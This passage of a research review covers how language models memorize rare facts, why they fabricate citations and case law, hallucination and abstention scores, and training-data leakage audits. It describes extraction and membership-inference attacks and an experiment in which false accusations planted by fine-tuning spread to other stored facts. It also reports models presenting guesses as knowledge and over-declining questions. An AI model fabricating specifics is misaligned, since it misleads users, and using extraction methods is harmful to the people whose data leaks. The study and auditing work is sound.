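Zhou and colleagues expect memorizing rare examples to hurt when the examples are mislabelled or happen to occur alongside some other feature. If the only photograph of a rare duck shows it beside a red boat, a network may store the boat. This is consistent with the ImageNet result, which is an average over useful and harmful cases, but memorization could be harmful on average in data with more errors or coincidences. In Feldman's theorem, too, fitting a singleton becomes less valuable as labels become less reliable.

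Memorized errors may also do less damage than expected. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examines models that have memorized wrong answers to questions with an intermediate step, such as finding a person's mother before finding where she was born. Erasing the intermediate result inside the models made them substantially worse at recalling the wrong answers, though it harmed correct answers to new questions more. The models had apparently built the errors on their ordinary reasoning instead of replacing it.

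### Leaving documents out of language models

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the method to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. They took about 2.1 million documents each from RealNews (news), C4 (web pages) and English Wikipedia. For each collection, they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of those documents. They scored each document by its counterfactual memorization, measuring accuracy as the share of tokens a model predicts correctly.

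Accuracy was 16 to 17 points higher on training documents than on new ones, so the average score must be about 0.16 or 0.17. Unusual text, such as tables, foreign-language passages and text in capitals, scored highest. A notice in capitals from the American Jewish Congress scored 0.65. Reports of particular events came next, with 0.28 for a story about a suspended student in Texas. Formulaic notices about stock options scored under 0.04, because models that weren't trained on a particular notice were still trained on many like it.

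For the same reason, the score falls as the number of copies increases. Among the roughly 38,000 news documents with near-duplicates, the correlation between score and number of copies was −0.39. Verbatim memorization, by contrast, rises with repetition. An obituary that one newspaper printed once can therefore have a high counterfactual score even if no model could recite it.

Memorized documents helped the model predict new ones, but mostly where the wording overlapped. One report about a book by Pope Benedict XVI had a memorization score of 0.165 and an influence of 0.121 on an almost identical report from another website. A report on a turkey recall had a higher score, 0.209, but its influence on another outlet's separately written story was only 0.036. Above a score of 0.4, influence dropped sharply, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of these documents are low-quality text that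 doesn't help predict other documents.

This supports Feldman's theory less strongly than the image experiments do. Zhang and colleagues measured influence on one document at a time, so they have no counterpart to the 3.4 points of accuracy lost on ImageNet. They also trained for 60 passes over the data. Accuracy on new documents began to fall after about five passes while memorization kept growing, so most passes added memorization that lowered average accuracy. They suspect that larger models might show strong influence between documents that share facts but no wording, which is the kind of influence that matters for recalling a birthday.

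### How a model learns about invented people

It is hard to count how often a fact appears in natural text, because the same birthday can be phrased in many ways. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing people. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 44 million parameters (excluding token embeddings) on biographies of fictional people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and home city. They tested it on each person using sentence patterns that had not been used for that person in training, so it could not answer correctly just by remembering a sentence.

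The model learned in three phases. It quickly learned how common each answer was, such as which cities many people came from. Its performance then plateaued at the level achievable from these overall frequencies alone. After the plateau, it began to connect individual names with facts. The plateau lasted about 0.43 × N^0.81 training steps for N people, or roughly 750 steps for 10,000 people and 4,800 for 100,000.

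During the plateau, the model was learning to look facts up. Attention, the part of a transformer that carries information from earlier words to the word the model is predicting, gradually learned to carry the person's name to the place where the answer goes. To test this, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model with attention patterns copied from one that had finished the plateau, and the new model had no plateau.

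When some people appeared much more often than others, the model got through the plateau sooner, because it could build the lookup mechanism from the people who appeared often, but it then took longer to learn the rare people. The plateau was shortest when frequencies fell off somewhat less steeply than under Zipf's law. When the population was large, training first on a small group and then evenly on the whole population worked better than any fixed distribution. Common facts can thus help a model learn rare ones, though the rare ones must still appear often enough themselves.

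The finding most relevant to honesty is that as soon as the model began to recall people in its training data, it also began to make confident wrong predictions about people who weren't in it. Until then, it had correctly spread its probability over the possible answers. It was still less confident on average about people outside the training data, so the two groups could be told apart in aggregate.

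Kalai and Vempala's bound doesn't predict this, because it describes guesses that come from calibrated probabilities, and here the probabilities were wrong. A likely reason is that everyone in the training data appeared repeatedly, so the loss hardly ever penalized confidence about an unfamiliar name. Natural text keeps introducing new names, which should make a model less confident about them. Miao and Kearns varied this factor, the singleton rate, in their simulations.

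### Adding new facts after pretraining

Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on new people. Within a few hundred steps, it forgot much of what it had learned about the original people, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies back into the training data reduced the forgetting but didn't prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns hardly changed, which suggests that the forgetting occurred in the feed-forward layers, where transformers seem to store associations between names and facts. A small network without attention showed the same pattern of forgetting.

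An earlier experiment on a much larger model found slower damage. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used Google's PaLM 2-S and real facts from Wikidata, written as questions and answers. They first sorted the facts by how well the model already knew them. They tried ten prompts for each question, taking the model's top answer and 16 random samples each time. A fact was "highly known" if the top answer was always right, "maybe known" if it was sometimes right, "weakly known" if only random samples were ever right, and "unknown" if no answer was right. About 36% of the facts were unknown.

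They then fine-tuned the model on facts from one category at a time and tested it on questions about other facts. The table gives accuracy at the best stopping point, which came after five to ten passes, and after 50 passes, when the model had learned all its fine-tuning examples.

| Fine-tuning facts | All test questions: best point | After 50 passes | Highly known test facts: best point | After 50 passes |
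|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After learning the unknown facts in full, the model gave wrong answers to 44% of questions that it had previously always answered correctly. In mixed datasets the damage grew in a straight line:

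accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of examples that are known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that are unknown and learned)

For a dataset that is half known and half unknown, this gives 40.6% if the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% once it has learned everything. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, so stopping early avoided nearly all the harm. With early stopping, removing the unknown examples from the data made almost no difference.

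The timing differed between the two studies. The small model lost old knowledge before it gained any new knowledge, whereas PaLM 2-S lost it while learning the new facts. Model size may explain the difference, or it may be that the small model had learned only biographies, so new ones interfered with everything it had learned. Gekhman and colleagues used test accuracy as a proxy for hallucination. That is reasonable when a model always answers, but it doesn't distinguish a forgotten fact from one the model still stores and fails to produce.

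*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes two follow-up studies that suggest mechanisms for these hallucinations. Kang and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions the way its unfamiliar fine-tuning examples were answered. If those answers were confident, the model answers confidently too. Sun and colleagues found that after a model learns a new fact, the words of its answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned that a man was born in Toledo may start naming Toledo in answers about other people.

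### Thresholds in mixed data

In ordinary pretraining, facts about people compete with a vast amount of other text. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text and trained open Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the mixture. The models learned almost nothing from the biographies until these reached a certain share of the data, then suddenly learned a great deal.

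With 320,000 biographies and a 70-million-parameter model, recall stayed near zero until biographies made up about 30% of the training text. With 1.28 million biographies and a 410-million-parameter model, recall was near zero when biographies made up 30% of the text, but reached 80% when they made up 40%. Recall jumped in the same way when Gu and colleagues held that share fixed and varied the model's size.

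Longer training barely helped below the threshold. At a 20% share, the 70-million-parameter model saw each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them. Allen-Zhu and Li had measured about 2 bits of storage per parameter after 1,000 presentations, but they trained their models on biographies alone. The raw count also mattered little for the 410-million-parameter model, which recalled nearly nothing after about 200 appearances per biography at a 20% share, but 80% after about 100 appearances at a 40% share, a count implied by Gu and colleagues' figures.

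Their explanation is that a model of limited capacity stores whatever reduces its loss most. One more bit about a fact that makes up a share f of the training text lowers the loss by f. One more bit about general web text lowers it by an amount that shrinks as the model grows, because the loss on web text follows a power law in model size M:

web loss = C + A × M^(−α), so the value of one more bit ≈ Aα/M^(α+1)

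The model should therefore store the fact only if f is greater than Aα/M^(α+1). Below that level, the bit is more useful for web text, however long training lasts. For web text, α was about 0.28, so the threshold should fall in proportion to 1/M^1.28. In an experiment with 10,000 biographies of widely varying frequency, Gu and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.15. At that rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

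Counting singletons misses this cause of missing knowledge, because a model can see a birthday a hundred times and still have to guess it. The same cause suggests an odd remedy, which is to remove some facts from the training data. For the 410-million-parameter model, Gu and colleagues kept only a quarter of the 1.28 million biographies and repeated each one more often, so that biographies still made up the same share of the text. Recall over the full set rose from near zero to 23.5%, which was almost every biography the model had seen. Keeping 56% raised recall to 39.8%, but at 62.5% it fell back to near zero because each biography was again too rare.

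Adding short restatements also worked. The researchers supplemented real Wikipedia biographies with lines that gave only a name, birth date and occupation. When these lines amounted to 30% of the length of the original biographies, the model learned 20 times as many facts, even though the total share of biographical text stayed the same.

Real facts are more varied than invented biographies, so Gu and colleagues expect each fact to have its own threshold and the jumps across natural data as a whole to be less abrupt. They tested this on three families of open models, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often a subject appears on the web. The minimum popularity at which models answered reliably about a subject fell roughly as a power law with model size, at different rates in different families.

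### Whether memorized rarities help elsewhere

Three lines of experiment test whether memorized material helps a model do more than answer questions about that material. If it did not, a developer who expected few such questions might safely let the model forget it.

Zhou and colleagues' theorem about combining rare features depends on most training examples containing at most one of them. Once the model has learned the common features from many examples, it can subtract their effect to find the value of the rare one. The argument fails when rare features often occur together, and in their simulations errors grew as these features became more frequent.

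The table shows the results of the image-adding experiment, in which each test case combined two of the ten characters that appeared once in training. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept some of the networks from memorizing.

| How the network processes the three images | Test loss with memorization | Test loss with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, then adds the results | 0.18 | 2.87 |
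| Separately, then a linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Separately, then a two-layer network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| All together | 22.97 | 23.65 |

The weight decay raised the training loss far less, to at most 0.05. The comparison is slightly imprecise because weight decay affects more than memorization. The test cases also reused the images from training, so they tested whether a network could recombine what it had stored, not whether it could recognize the same character in someone else's handwriting.

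Wu and colleagues asked whether a language model can use facts it learned purely by repetition. They invented 100 facts for each of five relations, such as "mother", and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on bare strings in which a meaningless symbol joined two names. After 20 passes, they showed the model one ordinary phrasing of the question for half of the facts. It then answered correctly 76% of the time, on average, across ten phrasings it hadn't seen in training. In one test with 100 facts about authors, showing the model one fact in one phrasing was enough for it to reach 76% on new phrasings. They found the same pattern across eight models of up to 14 billion parameters.

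Accuracy on new phrasings of the author questions rose from 35% with three passes of memorization to 98% with ten. Combining facts was harder. The model memorized who was whose mother, then learned where the children had studied, and had to say where a given mother's child had studied. Accuracy was 14% without memorization and stayed there through 15 passes before rising to 36% at 20. The same model scored 95% when both facts were in the prompt, so it combined facts much less reliably from memory.

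The same flexibility allows falsehoods to be attached to stored facts. After the model had memorized 100 mothers and children, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it on statements that 50 of the mothers were abusing their children. The model extended the accusation to the other 50 mothers. It still correctly answered who the mother was, so someone checking only the true facts would not notice the problem.

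Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied rare skills in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. In their theory, a model has room for a limited number of features and keeps those with the highest utility. A feature's utility is how often its task appears multiplied by how much the feature matters to that task. Suppose one task makes up 92% of the data and another 8%, and the features of each have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's features then have utilities of 0.92, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.06, while the rare task's best feature has 0.08. A model with room for three features would learn only features of the common task, and it would need room for a fourth to learn one from the rare task.

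Small models also forget. Each example of the rare task changes the weights a little, and in a small model the updates for common tasks undo that change before the next example appears. A large model has already learned the common tasks well, so their updates are weak and the changes from the rare task accumulate.

Huang and colleagues tested this by pretraining OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of two artificial tasks into the text: comparing tokens according to a hidden order, and addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The frequency of these examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies, and they also solved examples withheld from training. Models learned less when the same total number of comparison examples came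 in widely spaced clumps.

The researchers also measured how much the updates from ordinary text overlapped with the direction that the comparison task needed. In the 20-million-parameter model the overlap averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch. In the 1-billion-parameter model it was close to zero. Huang and colleagues conclude that retaining rare examples for longer lets a model gather enough of them to find the pattern behind them. This is a benefit of memorization that Feldman's theorem doesn't cover. The benefit doesn't apply to birthdays, which have no pattern to find, although a model should forget them between encounters in the same way.

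### From small models to frontier models

Experiments with invented facts can support conclusions about cause that natural text can't. When two training runs differ only in how often a biography appears, the difference in recall must come from frequency. But these experiments simplify the world. Nearly all the facts in the biography experiments appeared dozens or thousands of times, so the results provide little direct evidence about a birthday that appears once. The models also weren't trained to say "I don't know", which developers normally add later, and their overconfidence about strangers may partly come from training data that contained no strangers.

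Small models can also mislead because a model below a threshold size recalls almost nothing, which doesn't show how much a larger model would recall from the same data. Gu and colleagues therefore warn developers against using small models to decide which knowledge-rich data to include.

A curve fitted to small models gives a rough estimate of the threshold for larger ones. For the 410-million-parameter model, the threshold lay where each biography made up about 2.7 parts in ten million of the training text. With the measured exponent of 1.15, a model a thousand times larger would have a threshold about 2,900 times lower, or around ten appearances of a 100-token biography in ten trillion tokens of text. With an exponent of 1, it would be 27 appearances. A private citizen's single obituary would fall well short in either case. However, the estimate extrapolates across three orders of magnitude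 in model size, and a modest error in the exponent changes the result several-fold.

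## Recall and fabrication in trained language models

In experiments with invented biographies, researchers decide how often each fact appears. No one controls how often real birthdays appear in the training text of a general-purpose model, so researchers studying these models have to count facts in the text afterwards or estimate from outside evidence how common each one is. They find the same dependence on frequency and model size. They also measure how often widely used models answer falsely when they don't have the right answer.

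### Counting the documents behind an answer

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents were relevant to each question in two large sets of factual questions. Their software went through 2.1 terabytes of training text and recorded which people, places and things each document mentioned. For a question asking in what city the poet Dante was born, any document that mentioned both Dante and Florence counted as relevant.

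The count is rough, because a document can mention both Dante and Florence without saying where Dante was born. The researchers read one relevant document for each of 300 questions. A third of these documents contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% had some related information. A count of three therefore means that roughly one document gives the answer.

BLOOM is an open family of models with 560 million to 176 billion parameters. On the question set TriviaQA, the largest model's accuracy rose from 25% for questions with about ten relevant documents to over 55% for those with about 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest model was more than four times as accurate as the smallest.

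Accuracy depended more on how often the two entities appeared together than on how often either appeared alone. Among questions whose entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy no longer rose with the number of documents that mentioned only one of them. A model can be trained on thousands of documents that mention Dante and still miss a fact that only a couple of them link to him.

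Kandpal and colleagues tested whether rare questions are harder to understand. Human annotators who could see the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. This rules out confusing questions as the explanation, though the annotators were reading while the models were working from memory.

### Deleting the documents and training again

To test for causation, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of web pages. They chose 100 questions from each frequency band (1 to 10 relevant documents, 10 to 100, and so on), deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those with few, because the first model had rarely answered those correctly either.

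The experiment is good evidence that training documents cause a model to recall common facts. It shows less about rare facts, only that a handful of documents did little to help a model of this size. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the new model trained for 30% fewer steps, so part of the drop may come from shorter training.

Few of these questions are about facts as rare as a birthday mentioned in a single obituary. Most TriviaQA questions have 100 to 100,000 relevant documents, and the researchers dropped every question for which they counted none because they assumed their software had missed something.

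Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer rare questions well. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. If that trend continued, matching human accuracy would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters. The paper's introduction, however, gives 10¹⁵ as an example of the size needed for competitive accuracy. This thousandfold difference suggests that the estimate is very uncertain. Reaching the larger figure also requires extending the trend nearly seven orders of magnitude beyond the largest model tested and assuming that models grow but training does not otherwise improve.

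They doubted that more text would help much, because facts that are rare in one training collection tend to be rare in others. Across five collections, the rank correlations between document counts for the same questions ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

### Asking 38 models for references

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) compared 38 models from many developers on one kind of fact, scholarly references. They asked each model for ten references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from "Energy", with 8.6 million works in the research catalogue OpenAlex, to "School dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. The models returned 8,913 references.

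An automated service called SourceVerify searched several catalogues for each reference and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the entries it found. It then gave the reference a score that increased with matches and decreased with contradictions. For example, a reference to a real paper scores 0.6 out of 1 if it has the wrong year and no identifier but is otherwise correct. A language model also rated each reference's relevance to the topic. The measure of quality is the product of the two scores.

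Matthew Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four authors evaluated it against human judgements. Its results matched those judgements on 94% of 301 ratings, and SourceVerify never accepted a fabricated reference. Its only errors were failures to confirm real papers, most likely because each of those references had at least one detail wrong.

For 16 models that use all their parameters on every token, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the best-fitting curve was:

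quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic. The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. The formula gives these values:

| Model size | Topic with 1,000 works | Topic with 1 million works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.25 | 0.57 |
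| 405 billion | 0.51 | 0.81 |

The curve accounts for 60% of the variance in quality. Model size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 points. Much of the remainder comes from differences in training. For example, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B have about the same number of parameters, but Llama scored 0.32 and Qwen3 scored 0.05. Extrapolating from a single model family, as with BLOOM, can therefore be very misleading.

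Quality rose with the number of works on a topic in 37 of the 38 models. The best of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and averaged 0.85. It scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on preventing rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on that topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. (The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion.)

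### From templates to garbled details

The smallest models mostly imitated the form of a reference. SourceVerify could confirm only 22 of the 215 references from Llama 3.2 1B. Eight of the model's nine political science references were to Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971), with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics.

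Larger models invented less, but they also mixed up details of real papers. Smith and colleagues give figures for three sizes of Llama:

| Model size | Fully verified | In between | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 30% | 28% | 42% |
| 70 billion | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| 405 billion | 72% | 15% | 13% |

The middle column contains real papers with wrong details, along with references that needed a human check.

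The instructions were to give ten references and no commentary, so a model that followed them couldn't mark an entry as uncertain. A model could still have given a shorter list or declined, but the models supplied 98% of the references requested, and Smith and colleagues record only one refusal, by GPT-5 Nano on biometric voter registration.

### What the number of works on a topic measures

The researchers had no access to the models' training data, so they couldn't measure how often each paper appeared in it. They used the number of works on the paper's topic as a rough substitute. A large literature probably means more mentions of its best-known papers, but also many more papers. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate how often the training text repeats a fact from how many facts there are to learn.

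Low quality on small topics could also reflect a shortage of papers to choose from, even if the model recalls each paper as well as it does on large topics. When the task is to list ten papers, a model can choose the ones it has stored best from a topic with a million works, but on a topic with 32 it has to know nearly a third of everything written.

Comparison with the experiments of Gu and colleagues suggests that the number of works on a topic is a loose substitute for how often a fact appears. In their experiments, which controlled the frequency of each fact, a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. In the formula above, a model ten times larger does equally well on topics with about 1,650 times fewer works. The two studies measure different outcomes, but a gap in this direction makes sense if a literature ten times larger only modestly raises the number of mentions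 of each paper.

Citation counts are a more direct measure because they belong to individual papers. Among the references that SourceVerify confirmed as real, the median paper from Llama 3.1 8B had 2,419 citations, while the median from Llama 3.1 405B had 806. Across ten models, larger models tended to recall less-cited papers, with a rank correlation of −0.79 between model size and median citation count.

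Smith and colleagues explain the curve by superposition, which means that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so their representations overlap. When the network recalls one fact, others interfere. More mentions of a fact strengthen its signal, and a larger network reduces the interference. The researchers inferred this from how recall varied with model size and how often a fact appeared, without examining the inside of any model. The competition for storage that Gu and colleagues describe would also mean that rarer facts require larger models.

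### Why models invent citations

Models often fabricate citations, which Kalai and Vempala's singleton bound doesn't explain, since most articles are mentioned more than once.

A paper that isn't a singleton may still be mentioned too rarely for a model to learn. If the extrapolation from Gu and colleagues' experiments holds, this is true of a paper in five reference lists, even for a model with about 400 billion parameters. A paper can also be famous among researchers but obscure on the web. *Head-to-Tail* (2023), which divided the subjects of its questions by popularity, is consistent with this. GPT-4 correctly answered 48% of general questions about the most popular subjects, but only 16% of questions about the most popular academic subjects.

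The pairing result from Kandpal and colleagues also applies to authors and titles, since an author's name may be common in the training data while its pairing with a particular title is rare. When Kalai and colleagues asked a widely used chatbot three times for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong.

Another explanation is poor representation, where a paper appeared in the training data often enough for the model to store something about it, but the model can't reproduce it accurately. A reference has many parts, and a mistake in any of them makes it wrong. If a model gets each of five details right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the whole reference is right only 59% of the time.

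Badhe and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. Tokenization splits rare names into many fragments, which makes them harder to learn. Later training on common text can overwrite a rare fact. Even if the model retains the fact, common settings for generating text discard the least likely next tokens, and the correct one may be among them. A more familiar surname or journal can then take its place.

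Rarity and poor representation should cause different errors. A model that stored nothing about a paper has to invent a title, while one that stored it badly should give a real title with a wrong year or co-author. In the Llama results, unverified references made up 60% of the 8-billion-parameter model's failures but less than half of the 405-billion-parameter model's. This suggests that garbled memory accounts for a larger share of failures as models grow. The test is rough because an invented reference can resemble a real paper by chance.

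Models may also make some errors because they fail to use information they have stored. Hermes, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B, scored 0.88 for authenticity, compared with 0.78 for the base model. The fine-tuning may have added some bibliographic knowledge, but it seems more likely to have mainly helped the model produce what it had already stored.

### Fabricated cases in court filings

Legal citations show a similar pattern. Badhe and colleagues report that models can do well on bar exam questions but often hallucinate about local statutes and rarely cited cases. Court opinions, like journal articles, are cited in a standard form, which a model can easily imitate without knowing a suitable case.

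*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, the court imposed sanctions of more than $110,000 on lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations.

More lawyers may have used AI, and more judges and opponents may have checked their citations, so the eightfold rise doesn't mean that models became eight times less reliable. The tracker also omits false citations that nobody noticed. It shows that fabricated specifics reach courts in large numbers, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many filings lawyers prepared with AI.

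### Scores that separate wrong answers from abstentions

Accuracy alone can't distinguish a model that invents a case from one that says it doesn't know any. Some newer tests therefore report wrong answers and abstentions separately. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a widely used one, built by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. It reports two figures besides accuracy:

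- Net score = percentage right − percentage wrong
- Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all responses that aren't correct, including partial answers and abstentions

The table compares recent results with two others. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, and 100Q-Hard is an internal Anthropic test of difficult ones. Where a source doesn't give the percentage wrong or the hallucination rate, the table shows a value calculated from the source's other figures.

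| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 33% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100Q-Hard | 60.1% | 27.0% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5 | AA-Omniscience | 65.4% | 22.0% | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience | 67.2% | 23.8% | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 57% |
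| Gemini 4 Carbon | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | At least 45% | At most 2.3% | 4.2% |

The SimpleQA figures, which Kalai and colleagues published in 2025, show why accuracy is a poor measure of honesty. The two models got almost the same number of questions right, but o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers because it abstained on only 1%, while the other model abstained on 52%. The Mythos Preview result comes from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's published evaluation of that model. Anthropic ran this test without web search.

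A model can have both high accuracy and a high hallucination rate, because the hallucination rate excludes the questions it got right. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy it had yet measured. But the model gave wrong answers to almost three quarters of the questions it didn't get right. Compared with Fable 5, it gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong answers per hundred questions, so its net score didn't change.

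Claude Fable 5.2 currently leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in both accuracy (79%) and net score (67 points). Those figures imply that 12% of its responses were wrong. If only its right and wrong answers are counted, about 13% were wrong, even though its hallucination rate is 57%. A model that got 95 of 100 questions right and guessed wrongly on the other five would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

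A low rate can be just as misleading, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In September, the small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results, at 1%.

Gemini 4 Carbon is more informative because it combines a low rate with substantial knowledge. Voss describes its 4.2% as the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly. It therefore answered at most 2.3% of all the questions wrongly. Its net score is below those of the three leading versions of Fable 5.2, so its accuracy is at most about 66%. It must have declined or only partly answered at least about a third of the questions.

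These results differ greatly from the first ones. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that when Artificial Analysis released the test in November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with a net score of 13, and only four of 40 models scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate was 88%. Version 1.1 of the test later removed questions that had become too easy, but this should have little direct effect on the hallucination rate, which ignores correct answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's improvement over earlier ones to fewer hallucinations.

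The net score still rewards some guessing. A right answer gains one point, a wrong one loses one, and an abstention scores zero, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. That threshold may suit a quiz, but in a court filing a false citation can do much more harm than a missing one, and a lawyer might want the model to answer only when it is almost certain.

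Developers' own tests can be harder to interpret. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reports the model's safety and performance tests. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, said it gave "barely any details" about an internal hallucination test and omitted the number of questions (Fortune, 2026).

None of these scores measures recall of singletons. Artificial Analysis draws its questions from authoritative academic and industry sources, which are unlikely to include a private citizen's obituary, so a model that handles these questions well could still invent that person's birthday.

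### Signs that a model lacks an answer

An invented birthday is harder to excuse as an honest error if the model had some usable sign that it didn't know the date. The abstention scores are indirect evidence that such signs exist. At least 95% of the answers Gemini 4 Carbon gave were right. If it had declined questions at random, it should have been able to answer those about equally well, for an overall accuracy of about 95%. The most accurate model on the test reached only 79%, so Carbon must have had some way to distinguish questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

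The SimpleQA results support the same conclusion. If o4-mini had declined half the questions at random, its accuracy would have fallen from 24% to about 12%. The newer model declined slightly more than half and answered 22% of all questions correctly. The two models may have stored different facts, but without selective abstention, the newer model would have needed to know much more than o4-mini to get this result.

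These comparisons show that a signal affects behaviour, but not where it is in the network or what it represents. If internal states track recall rather than truth, as *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* concludes, they could flag an invented dissertation title but would be less useful for catching the wrong year on a citation of a well-known paper.

When a model confidently cites a paper that does not exist, it is more likely to be presenting a guess as knowledge, because it may have had signs that it lacked the information. A wrong year attached to a real paper may be an ordinary memory error. It could also be a guess, though, since a model could have a clear signal about the paper and a weaker, separate one about the year.

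Differences in training may explain why some capable models use such signals less than others. Fable 5.2 gets more questions right than Carbon, so less knowledge overall doesn't explain its much higher hallucination rate. It may answer at lower confidence, or its internal signals may be less reliable. The published scores are consistent with both explanations.

A model with a low hallucination rate can also know more than its answers show. Badhe and colleagues warn that later training can teach models to hedge or decline obscure questions to avoid being wrong, even when the pretrained model stored the answers. The scores count an abstention the same whether the model lacks the fact or could have given it. Evaluators could estimate how often each happens by asking the declined questions again and requiring an answer. Many correct answers would mean the model had stored facts it said it didn't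 know.

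## Audits of what models reveal about rare people and texts

A model can store a private citizen's birthday without stating it in ordinary conversation, and someone may still be able to extract it. Leakage audits measure this risk by testing how much a person with access to a model can learn about its training data.

### Recovering text and detecting membership

An extraction test checks whether a model outputs passages or personal details from its training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, which uses known passages of 100 tokens. A passage counts as extracted if the model, given the first half, produces the second half exactly.

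Membership inference only tries to establish whether a record was in the training data. The auditor gives each record a score, such as the probability the model assigns to it, and checks whether records from the training data score higher than similar records from outside it. The usual summary is the AUC, the chance that a random training record scores higher than a random outside one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a clinic trained a model only on its cancer patients, showing that someone was in the data would reveal that they had cancer.

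Recovering a record also shows that it was in the training data, but an auditor can often detect this without recovering anything. Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, audited four models of DNA sequences with three tests: how well each model predicted its training data, whether it reproduced artificial sequences planted there, and whether an auditor could tell if a given sequence had been in the training data (membership inference). Different models showed memorization on different tests, so an auditor who ran only one could have passed a model that leaks. A genomic leak is serious because people can't change their genomes and because the leak also exposes their relatives.

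An attack's average success rate can hide the people most at risk. If an attack identifies 1% of patients with certainty and does no better than guessing on the rest, its AUC is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5, or 0.505, which looks harmless. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues note in *TRAP* (2026) that Knolle and colleagues found this pattern in medical imaging models. The attack barely beat chance overall but identified some patients almost perfectly, and these patients came disproportionately from under-represented groups. This fits Feldman's theory, and it means that audits need to report results for individuals.

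### The early audits

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues recovered word-for-word training text, including contact details, from OpenAI's GPT-2. Nasr and colleagues did the same with ChatGPT in 2023, showing that training it to behave as an assistant had not removed the stored text.

According to Nemecek and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues also found that extraction increases with model size, the number of copies of the text in the training data, and prompt length. Each relationship is log-linear, so doubling any one of these adds roughly the same amount of extraction each time.

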